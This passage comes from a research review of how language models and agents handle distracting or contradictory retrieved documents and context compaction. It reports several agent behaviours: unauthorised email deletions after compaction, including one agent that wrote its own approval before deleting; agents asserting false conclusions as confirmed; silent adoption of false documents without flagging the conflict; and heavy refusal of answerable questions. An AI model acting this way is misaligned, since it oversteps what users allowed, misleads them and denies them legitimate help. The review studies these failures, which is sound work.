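| Ten irrelevant | 10.7% | 36.3% | 53.0% |
| One with the answer, nine irrelevant | 86.3% | 0% | 13.7% |

With ten irrelevant documents, the model refused far more often. Right answers fell by 29 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by only four. The model refused 35.5% of the questions it could answer without documents and, judging from the study's figures, about 37% of the others. Its refusals therefore had almost nothing to do with whether it could answer without documents.

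Among the questions it did attempt, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.8%. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as strongly overconfident in this condition. Here they measure confidence as agreement, the share of 16 sampled answers that match the most common one. Confidence was too high for the accuracy that remained, but it did not simply rise, because agreement became more scattered.

Other measures of confidence gave a different result. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) with no documents and with ten irrelevant ones.

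| How the study measured confidence | Llama, English | Qwen, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the same reply, one answer | 0.445 → 0.139 | 0.477 → 0.441 |
| Stated in the same reply, five answers | 0.253 → 0.186 | 0.173 → 0.170 |
| Stated in a second reply, one answer | 0.339 → 0.190 | 0.448 → 0.338 |
| Stated in a second reply, five answers | 0.225 → 0.190 | 0.204 → 0.165 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.127 → 0.192 | 0.250 → 0.261 |
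| Lead of the top answer over the second | 0.104 → 0.162 | 0.201 → 0.182 |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.126 → 0.305 | 0.253 → 0.256 |

Calibration improved for all four kinds of stated confidence in both languages. The three measures based on sampling got worse in five of six comparisons, and two other measures based on how similar the sampled answers were got worse in both languages. So irrelevant documents made the models more overconfident by some measures and less badly calibrated by others. The scores exclude refused questions, so part of each change may come from which questions remained.

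With one useful document among ten, the Brier score for agreement dropped to 0.026 in English and 0.078 in Chinese, and the models became slightly underconfident on most kinds of question.

Training had mixed effects. One method uses examples without documents to train a model to write "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. With ten irrelevant documents present, this training raised the rate at which Qwen refused questions it could answer from 35.5% to 67.8%. The rate fell to 27.0% when Zhou and colleagues included irrelevant documents in the training examples and trained the model to answer or refuse depending on whether it could answer. The share of questions the model handled properly, by answering correctly or refusing when it couldn't answer, rose from 29% to 62%.

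### Obvious failures and near misses

In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) directly compared irrelevant and incomplete documents. They selected 30 questions from the TrustLLM benchmark, put them in multiple-choice form with "I don't know" as an option, and paired each one with three short texts. The relevant text contained the answer. They usually made the incomplete text by deleting the sentences that gave the answer. The irrelevant text belonged to a different question.

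Across four versions of the instructions, GPT-4.1 chose "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs with irrelevant text, and Mistral Small 3.1 did so in all 120. With the plainest instructions, GPT-4.1 confidently answered 19 of 30 questions when the text was incomplete, almost as many as the 22 it answered when the text was relevant. The comparable number for irrelevant text is at most 6, since GPT-4.1 gave only six confident answers across all four versions. Mistral confidently answered fewer questions than GPT-4.1, 8 with incomplete text and 19 with relevant text.

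"Confident" here means that the model chose an answer other than "I don't know". The 19 confident answers were not necessarily errors. Only six questions were factual, and the others asked about personal preferences, morals and leading opinions. A model doesn't need a text to reasonably judge that peeking at an opponent's cards is wrong. On the preference questions, "I don't know" was the desired answer whatever the text contained.

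The plainest instructions told the model to answer "based solely on" the text, which makes refusal the right response to irrelevant text. GPT-4.1 sometimes answered anyway. When asked which holiday is related to the goddess Eostre, it said that the text had no information about her and then answered "Easter" from general knowledge. That is arguably the most useful reply, because the reader learns both the answer and where it came from. The experiment also didn't test the models without any text, so it can't show whether incomplete text made them more willing to answer than they would be with none.

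Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict this result, since their models answered 64% of questions when all ten documents were irrelevant. But the researchers picked those documents by searching for passages that resembled the question and reranking them, so Di Scala and colleagues would count many of them as near misses.

Models may not choose "I don't know" even when it is an option. In the medical test described earlier, Tahermazandarani and colleagues offered an option for insufficient information, and even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. The clinical details were complete and the wrong options were plausible, so the questions had no obvious flaw.

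Together, these results suggest that near misses are worse than obvious failures, because text that almost answers the question doesn't show the model that the search failed, as text on the wrong subject does. The search agents mentioned earlier fit this pattern, since the agent whose searches visibly failed gave fewer unsupported answers.

### What makes a passage distracting

Work on distractors gives this idea a stricter test. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question q with a single passage p that lacked the answer, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't answer the question. They define the distracting effect as

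DE(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p),

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. A model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also scores high, so the researchers use the measure mainly to rank passages for the same question.

They then placed weak distractors (DE below 0.2) and hard ones (DE above 0.8) next to a passage that did contain the answer. Weak distractors reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 81.1% to 80.1%, and hard ones reduced it to 75.2%. Across seven models, hard distractors reduced accuracy by about 6 to 11 points.

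Better search can make this problem worse. Among passages without the answer, those the retriever ranked higher were more distracting, and adding a reranker made the top results even more distracting. Presumably the features that mislead the reranker also mislead the model. The same passages also tended to distract different models, so a second model reading the same results may not be an independent check.

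Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write several kinds of distractors. Passages that were merely on a related topic distracted least. The most distracting kind, on average, contained a wrong answer and a warning that it was uncertain. For example, the small model Falcon-3-3B was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". Given a passage about other songs by Willie Nelson, it correctly answered *Honeysuckle Rose*. When the passage instead reported a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model gave that title, although the right passage was also in its context.

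So a related but wrong document may do the most harm when it contains something that could pass for the answer. A contract from the wrong supplier has a notice period that an agent could mistake for the right one, while a general article about contracts may not. This would also explain why real search results are often more distracting than text written to be on topic.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added documents to problems from 11 tests and left the original material in place. The added documents were either random or look-alikes that a language model wrote to match each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents and 38.3% with look-alikes. The average is a harmonic mean, so a few very low scores can reduce it sharply. The effect was uneven across the three tests that used retrieved documents.

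| Model and test | No distractor | Random document | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, SealQA | 60.4 | 51.2 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

On MultihopRAG, a random document hurt DeepSeek-R1's performance much more than a look-alike did. The pattern holds on average for all seven models in the study, though not on every test. But *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how models find one document among many, cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

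Lee and colleagues also turned the models into agents with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on problems without distractors, but worse with every kind of distractor. The researchers suggest that agents rely too readily on tool results and carry mistaken ideas from one step into the plan for the next. If so, a document that is almost relevant may harm an agent's work more than a chatbot's.

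### Whether bad documents raise confidence

These experiments measured accuracy or refusal. Liu and colleagues measured stated confidence as well. They gave small open models a passage with the right answer, then added two useless passages, either on the same subject or on an unrelated one. In both cases, average stated confidence rose and calibration got worse. This is direct evidence that adding useless text raised confidence, but the useful passage was still there, so it doesn't show that confidence rises when that passage is missing.

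Unrelated passages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by 8.6%. Related passages lowered it by 4.6%.

They also tested Llama with useless passages alone. Averaged over four question sets, ECE was almost the same with unrelated passages (0.273) as with related ones (0.258), but the individual sets differed widely. On Bamboogle, whose questions combine several facts, ECE was higher with related passages (0.331 against 0.225), while on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, it was much higher with unrelated ones (0.345 against 0.128). Related passages therefore don't reliably produce worse calibration than unrelated ones, at least when a language model has written the related passages to contain no answer.

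With passages from a real Wikipedia search, the same model had an average ECE above 0.4. Real results may include more passages with a convincing wrong answer, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect on confidence. As they added up to ten look-alikes to a question, the models' token probabilities became more spread out, a sign of lower confidence. The two studies measured confidence differently, and neither supports a general rule that bad documents make models more confident.

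Xie and colleagues come closest to comparing how models handle unanswerable questions with and without documents. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable half from about 56% to 69%, but it lowered the rate at which models declined the unanswerable half from about 54% to 48%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

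The search results seem to have mattered more than whether the model searched. Six of the models abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every informative document appeared to support some answer, but on 89% to 99% when every such document indicated that the question had no answer. The researchers sorted the questions by what the searches happened to return, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, a search on an obviously unanswerable question probably returns more pages that call it unanswerable.

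Such pages made up only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions, because people mostly write about what they know. For each question, Xie and colleagues added ten invented documents stating that there was no answer, but this raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the documents ranked too low in the search. Telling the models that they could decline to answer raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

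Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse more accurately. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on contexts they had reworded to introduce flaws. Even leading models refused correctly less than half the time when a task involved several documents. Neither larger size nor longer reasoning alone seemed to improve selective refusal, but the researchers found that training could.

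## Documents that contradict what the model knows

A false document leaves no visible gap, so an agent has reason to doubt it only if another document or the agent's own training supports a different answer. Researchers call this disagreement a knowledge conflict. Most of their experiments record which answer a model chooses, and fewer measure its confidence in that answer.

### How a conflict experiment works

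A typical experiment has four steps.

1. Ask the model a question with no documents, and record its answer (the prior answer) and, if possible, the probability it gives that answer.
2. Take a passage that contains the correct answer and replace that answer with a false one.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the context.
4. Record whether the model gives its prior answer, the passage's answer or something else, and how its confidence has changed.

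The experiment needs unaltered passages as well as the run without documents. Otherwise, a model that ignored every document would seem perfectly resistant to false ones.

Studies often summarise their results with the memorisation ratio, o / (o + s), where o is the share of questions on which the model keeps its original answer and s is the share on which it adopts the substitute. If a model keeps its answer 20% of the time, adopts the substitute 60% of the time and gives a third answer the rest of the time, the ratio is 0.25.

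### Results from 2021 to 2024

Early models often ignored the document. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) tested models on passages in which names, dates and numbers had been replaced. One passage was changed to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, instead of Germany, and the model still answered "Germany". The main model, a version of T5, rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. On questions similar to its training data, the memorisation ratio (the share of original answers among all original and substitute answers) rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest.

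These models tended to become less confident. Confidence was lower with the altered passage than with the original in about 74% of cases on familiar questions, and in 64% and 69% on two less familiar sets. Confidence fell least often, only 52% of the time, when the model adopted the substitute on questions whose answers it had not seen in training, which is where a fall would have been most useful.

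Models kept their own answers partly because the passages contradicting them were clumsy. Swapping a single name can produce a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and still places the Washington Monument there. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a complete, coherent passage for the opposing answer, and models then adopted that answer far more readily. They also mixed passages for and against each model's own answer. The table shows how often two models kept their own answer on PopQA, excluding replies that chose neither side.

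| Passages for the model's answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-4 favoured its own answer when the passages were evenly split, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. Since about half of its own answers were wrong, this bias could preserve existing errors as well as prevent new ones. Some other models' answers depended heavily on the order of the passages. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% of the time when the opposing passage came first.

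The models could also choose "Uncertain". ChatGPT did so 72% to 84% of the time when all the passages were irrelevant, but only 2% to 4% of the time when the context included two conflicting passages, one for each side.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both kinds of error in *ClashEval*, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They made ten altered versions of each numerical answer or date, ranging from slightly wrong to absurd, and three of each name or place.

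| Model | Only the prior answer was right: kept it | Only the prior answer was right: adopted the document's | Only the document was right: adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

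Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted falsehoods about twice as often as Claude Opus did. A model can therefore be better at resisting false documents without rejecting more true ones.

Models were somewhat less likely to adopt the document's answer when they were more confident in their prior answer. For every 10-point rise in the prior answer's probability, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject and the model. At that rate, even a rise from 0 to 100% would lower adoption by only 10 to 45 points. Models also rejected large falsehoods more often than small ones, so they are most exposed to errors that a person would also find hard to spot.

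### A drug dose with small and large errors

ClashEval includes a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer is 30 mg. These are GPT-4o's answers.

| Dose in the document | Multiple of the reference dose | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No document | | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
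| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

GPT-4o's prior answer was wrong, and the true document corrected it. The model rejected the absurd doses but accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the maximum. Distance from its prior answer of 20 mg can't fully explain this, because the model rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is.

Wu and colleagues don't give the probability of the 20 mg answer, though GPT-4o's average on the drug questions was 0.82. A calculation with invented numbers shows what a careful reasoner would do. Suppose that before reading anything, the reasoner gives 20 mg a probability of 0.80, 30 mg 0.10, 45 mg 0.02 and 300 mg 0.0001. A share r of documents are right, and a wrong document is equally likely to contain any of ten wrong doses. If the document gives a dose that had probability p, the new probability of that dose is

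pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)/10).

| Dose in the document | Probability before reading | After reading, r = 95% | After reading, r = 50% | After reading, r = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 45 mg | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 300 mg | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

If 95% of documents are right, the reasoner should accept 45 mg with 80% confidence, even though it is false here. Adopting a plausible falsehood is therefore not always a failure of reasoning. But if only 11% are right, roughly the share in ClashEval, the reasoner should keep its prior answer, even though it would then miss the true correction to 30 mg. The best response to a document depends on how reliable such documents usually are, which the reasoner can't learn from the document alone.

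### Whether confidence falls when sources disagree

The most direct evidence on stated confidence comes from the study by Liu and colleagues, which also tested irrelevant passages. They gave two small open models a passage with the right answer, then added two passages that supported a wrong one. The models picked one answer and, on average, stated about the same confidence as before the conflicting passages were added. Their confidence didn't rise, but it matched accuracy less well. ECE rose by 32% for one model and 35% for the other, and AUROC fell by 9% and 16%.

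An older finding points the same way. The 2026 paper *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* reports that Chen and colleagues found question-answering models poorly calibrated when retrieved passages disagree.

Token probabilities in ClashEval also suggest that having a document makes models more confident. The probabilities of answers given with a document clustered near the top of the scale, while those of answers given without one (prior answers) were spread almost evenly. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, and used the prior answer whenever it ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept a wrong prior answer about four times as often.

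The evidence on current models covers whether they mention a conflict, not their numerical confidence. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers kept questions on health, economics and psychology that every model reliably answered correctly, and wrote documents supporting a wrong option. In multiple-choice tests that also used two older question sets, every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses mentioned it.

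Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model followed the false document without comment. Some models, mainly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes pointed out the conflict but adopted the false answer anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also noted conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a user who saw only the answers would miss some of those conflicts.

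Luo and colleagues then embedded the documents in realistic writing tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. As the false documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. Although the models themselves rated plausibility, the pattern fits the earlier result that small falsehoods succeed more often than large ones. Whether the text was for private notes or for the public had little consistent effect on flagging.

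Agents can notice a conflict and then lose track of it before they finish. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that included Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands, an open agent program, with GPT-5. On short factual questions, two contradictory passages lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in all four set-ups that had results, none of which used Claude Code. Accuracy with GPT-5 fell from 58.4% to 3.2%. Choosing at random between a right and a wrong passage would score far higher, so the strict text matching used for scoring may account for some of the drop.

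On longer research tasks, Claude Code was good at recognising conflicts during its runs, but its wrong final answers often expressed no doubt. Mentions of the competing answers were concentrated in the first tenth of each run. On one set of tasks, an instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7%, while accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Sun and colleagues measured these admissions only in wrong answers, so GPT-5 may have begun to hedge on right ones too. The result still shows that GPT-5 could report doubt when asked, though it rarely did so by default.

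### When to defer to the context

A model should clearly defer to its context when the context is newer than its training data, but not when the context is false. GPT-4o answered only 9% of the news questions in ClashEval correctly from memory, but 97% when given the correct article. In May 2024, by contrast, Google's search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, taken from a forum joke and a satirical article.

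Researchers have proposed opposite rules for the cases in between. Longpre and colleagues treated reliance on memory as the fault and added altered passages to the training data. The memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unaltered but less familiar questions rose by 4 to 7 points. This training would presumably also make a model easier to mislead. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably tell which external source is true, so when it retrieves contradictory passages it should answer as if it had retrieved none. This rule protects a model with good knowledge, but a model with an outdated belief would ignore a correct news report that contradicts it.

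Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that any fixed rule must fail somewhere. When the context and the model disagree, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the context is right = prior odds × strength of the evidence.

The odds compare the context being right with the model being right. The prior odds depend on how often each is right in such conflicts, and the evidence is whatever separates the two cases, such as signs that the model knows this particular fact well. A fixed rule leaves out the prior odds. If a share π of contexts are right, its average score is

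S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every context is right and S(0) its score when every context is wrong. This is a straight line, so a rule that gains a lot from true contexts and loses a lot from false ones will do well in one setting and badly in another.

Pham Van and Tran tested this by changing the facts supplied with a question while keeping the question the same. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, methods that rely on the context scored 64 to 72 when the context was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. The model's memory alone scored about −1. If we take the two context scores as roughly 70 and −65, and π is the fraction of contexts that are right, following the context scores 135π − 65 on average. This beats memory only when more than about 47% of contexts are right.

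Adjusting the rule to the amount of disagreement doesn't solve this. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives the context more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. But with false contexts, the average measured disagreement was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so the size of the disagreement didn't indicate whether the model was right. When a Llama model was given false contexts for questions it could answer alone, it got 70% wrong with AdaCAD and 20% wrong without it.

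Their alternative has the model write down what it knows, estimates how reliable each statement is, and lets the user set how often the context is expected to be right. With Qwen it scored 45.3, against 29.4 for the best competing method. It did less well on other material. On ClashEval with Llama, it scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the document and often abstained scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, where Qwen was usually wrong, it scored 2.0, against 11.4 for reading the context. The method also needs someone to know how often the context is right. A fault in the scaffold could change that share unnoticed, and the agent would keep using the old figure.

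Luo and colleagues put more weight on disclosure, so a person can check the disputed claim. They expect a well-behaved model to flag conflicts more often when the false evidence looks more authoritative, because it can do more harm. But an authoritative source is usually also a better reason to change one's mind. Flagging the conflict while giving a provisional answer would satisfy both concerns, as long as someone reads the flag.

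### Losing the document that disagreed

An agent can disclose a conflict only while it can see it. If the context holds two documents that give different doses, comparing them is enough to raise doubt. If one drops out, nothing in the context contradicts the other. The only remaining check is the model's own knowledge, which may be weak or wrong.

In the olanzapine example, suppose again that 95% of documents are right and that their errors are independent. The agent now has one document that gives the dose as 30 mg and another that gives it as 45 mg. With the same invented starting probabilities, 30 mg has a probability of 0.80 and 45 mg has 0.16. If the scaffold loses the 30 mg document, the probability of 45 mg rises to 0.80, so the agent is as confident in the wrong dose as it was in the right one.

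Losing a document can also raise the agent's confidence. If the agent had initially given each of the two doses a probability of 0.10, reading both documents would raise each probability to 0.49. Losing either document would then raise the probability of the dose in the other to 0.95. Because the loss would remove evidence against the remaining document, the agent would go from having good reason to ask for help to having almost none.

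Two of the older experiments show a similar change in the answers that models choose. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 two passages against its own answer and one in favour, it kept its answer 50% of the time. Without the supporting passage, it kept its answer 9% of the time. In ClashEval, GPT-4o adopted a false document's answer in 58% of cases when it had only that document, but in 38% when it also had four others retrieved for the same question. Other documents can therefore reduce the influence of a false one, but neither comparison measured whether the models became more confident without them.

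A direct test would give an agent two contradictory documents, remove one, and measure its stated confidence and accuracy before and after. It should remove the true document in half the runs and the false one in the rest, since losing a false document ought to make the agent more confident. A scaffold could also keep a short record, separate from the documents, that the sources disagreed, so that the agent would still have a reason to doubt the remaining document after losing the other.

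## Summaries that replace an agent's history

An agent that loses one of two conflicting documents may still have its own earlier note that they disagreed. Compaction can remove that note too, because it replaces the agent's record of its work with something shorter. If the replacement is a summary, its new wording may also make an unresolved point seem settled.

### What happens during compaction

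A scaffold usually starts compaction when the history nears the limit of the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

ℓ(H) ≥ αL,

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window and α is a fraction set by the scaffold. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, α is typically 0.90 to 0.95. With a window of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.95, compaction starts at 190,000.

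Most agents then follow roughly the same steps.

1. The scaffold sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the work, with a fixed request for a summary. Pi, an open-source coding agent, asks for the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context.
2. The model writes the summary without knowing what the user will ask next.
3. The scaffold puts the summary in the context in place of the history. Some scaffolds also keep the latest messages or reload a few files.
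4. The agent carries on. The next compaction summarises this summary along with the newer work.

Some agents first try something cheaper than summarising. Claude Code shortens long tool outputs, and OpenCode can clear old ones. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that many scaffolds store the full history but don't go back to it for each summary because of the cost and time involved. Summarising 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Each compaction therefore starts from what the last one left, and whatever an earlier summary dropped stays lost unless the agent finds it elsewhere.

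In the tests by Wang and colleagues, summarizing shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The summaries were about as long as those of histories a tenth the length, so a smaller share survives as the history grows.

The main alternative is mechanical pruning, which keeps, shortens or deletes entries by fixed rules based on their type and position. It doesn't call a model, and the text it keeps is in the original words. Some pruning methods add a search tool, so the agent can look up deleted material once it knows what it needs.

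### One coding session, continued many times

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, compared these methods on a real failure. A user, played by another model, complained that text selected with the mouse in Pi pasted with stray line breaks and spaces, and asked for an extension to fix this. The agent, running the open model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could reach the object that controls Pi's screen, and decided to wrap that object's copy function so that ordinary selections would paste cleanly. It stated this decision only in its reasoning, not in its visible text.

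The first compaction happened before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user there was no way to hook into mouse copying. When the user objected, it found the hook again.

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session as it stood just before that compaction and continued it many times, changing only the compaction method. They compared Pi's default summary with two pruning tools, pi-vcc and their own transparent-compact-pi (TC).

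| | Default summary | pi-vcc | TC |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Restated | First request, cut short | All, word for word |
| Agent's visible text | Restated | Recent part only | All, word for word |
| Agent's reasoning | Hidden from the summariser | Removed | Removed, but searchable |
| States what is missing | No | No | Yes |
| Search tool | No | Yes, without reasoning | Yes, with reasoning |

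A run "kept the plan" if the agent's committed code intercepted Pi's own mouse copying. Three separate copies of Claude Opus scored the runs without knowing which method each run had used. The researchers also ran the session with compaction switched off and tested two reduced versions of TC.

| Method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| TC | 24 of 35 (69%) |
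| TC without its notices | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| TC without access to old reasoning | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Default summary | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 (34%) |

The researchers had registered the main comparisons in advance, and TC's lead over each alternative was statistically significant. Pruning alone can't explain that lead, because pi-vcc also prunes and did no better than the summary.

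The most likely explanation is that TC kept everything the agent had visibly written. The decision was in the deleted reasoning, but the agent then visibly wrote that it would check how extensions connect to the screen object. In the version of TC that couldn't search old reasoning, the agent kept the plan in 21 of the 28 runs (75%) where that sentence was quoted or paraphrased, and in 19 of the other 42 (45%).

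The same version of TC also outperformed the default summary with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, keeping the plan in 14 of 20 runs while the default summary kept it in none.

### Taking the summary's verdict as a finding

All 35 default summaries in the Qwen runs included a negative statement about reaching Pi's copy function, and 26 of them stated flatly that it couldn't be done. The agent had already concluded that it could, but the summariser's input left out the reasoning where the agent reached that conclusion. It contained only a long investigation with no visible solution.

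The agents often treated this verdict as their own finding. One wrote that the extension had no access to the screen object and added "Confirmed". Another wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to intercept copying. Most of these agents knew they were working from a summary, and 12 of them checked one of its claims, almost always a claim about trailing spaces that a quick test could settle.

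Woolford and Suzuki compare this to experiments on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected. Most people don't notice and go on to justify a choice they never made. In both cases, the substitute carries no sign that it came from someone else.

These remarks show certainty that the evidence didn't support. They don't show that confidence rose, because nobody measured it before and after compaction.

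The false verdict also can't be the whole cause of the failures. In the Qwen runs, the summary's claims had no clear link to whether the agent kept the plan, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary fairly quickly. With TC, which writes no summary, 8 of the 11 failed runs still ended with the agent believing that an extension couldn't intercept copying. With Terra, all 20 default summaries described a finished investigation that had found no hook, and all 20 runs failed. Without any successes for comparison, those runs can't show whether a milder summary would have helped.

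The uncompacted runs suggest another cause, which is that after compaction an agent could easily rediscover a problem without rediscovering the solution. Six of the 15 agents without compaction raised the same doubts about the hook, but each settled them in favour of the plan, usually within a step or two. Anyone reading Pi's code could have those doubts, but the answer to them was in the agent's earlier reasoning. Across all the compaction methods, agents that had stated the plan before rereading the main code file kept it in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for those that reread the file without the plan in mind.

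These results all come from one session, which stood out because compaction had derailed it. Woolford and Suzuki have found only a handful of similar cases, all less clear, so the results don't show how often compaction derails a session. They also designed the method that did best. Their readings of the agents' reasoning were exploratory and made with AI assistance, so the counts of kept plans are much firmer evidence than the explanations for them.

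### Notices about what was removed

TC tells the agent which kinds of content it has deleted, warns that the remaining statements are earlier claims to check against evidence, and explains how to search the full session. The plan was kept in 24 of 35 runs with these notices and 20 of 35 without them. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

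The notices did seem to change what agents looked for. With and without them, agents made 37 searches of the old session. With the notices, eight of those searches were for the design or earlier decisions. Six returned the plan, and five of those six agents started following it immediately and succeeded. Without the notices, no agent searched for the design, although the same tool could have returned it.

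An agent that can search its history may still not know what it is missing. One agent using pi-vcc retrieved its old file reads and searches but not the conclusions it had drawn from them. It wrote "Now I have the complete context" and built a keyboard shortcut instead.

Claude Code also gives the agent the location of the full transcript and a warning that the summary may be out of date, but then instructs it to continue "as if the break never happened". Woolford and Suzuki suspect that this suits strong models better than weaker ones, because strong models may work out for themselves when to check.

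### Instructions that vanish

The agent in that session had worked out the plan itself and could do so again from the code, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. In February 2026, a Meta alignment director said that an agent told to confirm before acting had started deleting emails from their inbox, reportedly after compaction.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent had a working delete tool. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on, but never approved a deletion. The researchers produced 20 compacted sessions and continued each with five different phrases, such as "Keep going."

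The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. The counts also make it possible to compare summaries that kept the instruction with those that dropped it.

| Instruction in the summary | Continuations | With unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Dropped | 75 | 28 (37%) |

In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. The agent followed the task description in its context and deleted them.

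When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but an agent can also break a rule that is in its context. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool. No session continued beyond 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the deletions might have happened anyway as the task went on. The percentages are also less certain than they look because the 100 continuations share only 20 histories.

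A larger test placed 15 instructions, such as using metric units or never opening a confidential folder, in long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share kept ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting. Instructions survived more often when they came late in the history or when the user repeated them or called them important.

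Asking the summariser to preserve such instructions helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of those in the chats. Wang and colleagues got better results by having a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, and attach the list to the compacted context. The lists kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

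### Why task scores hide the loss

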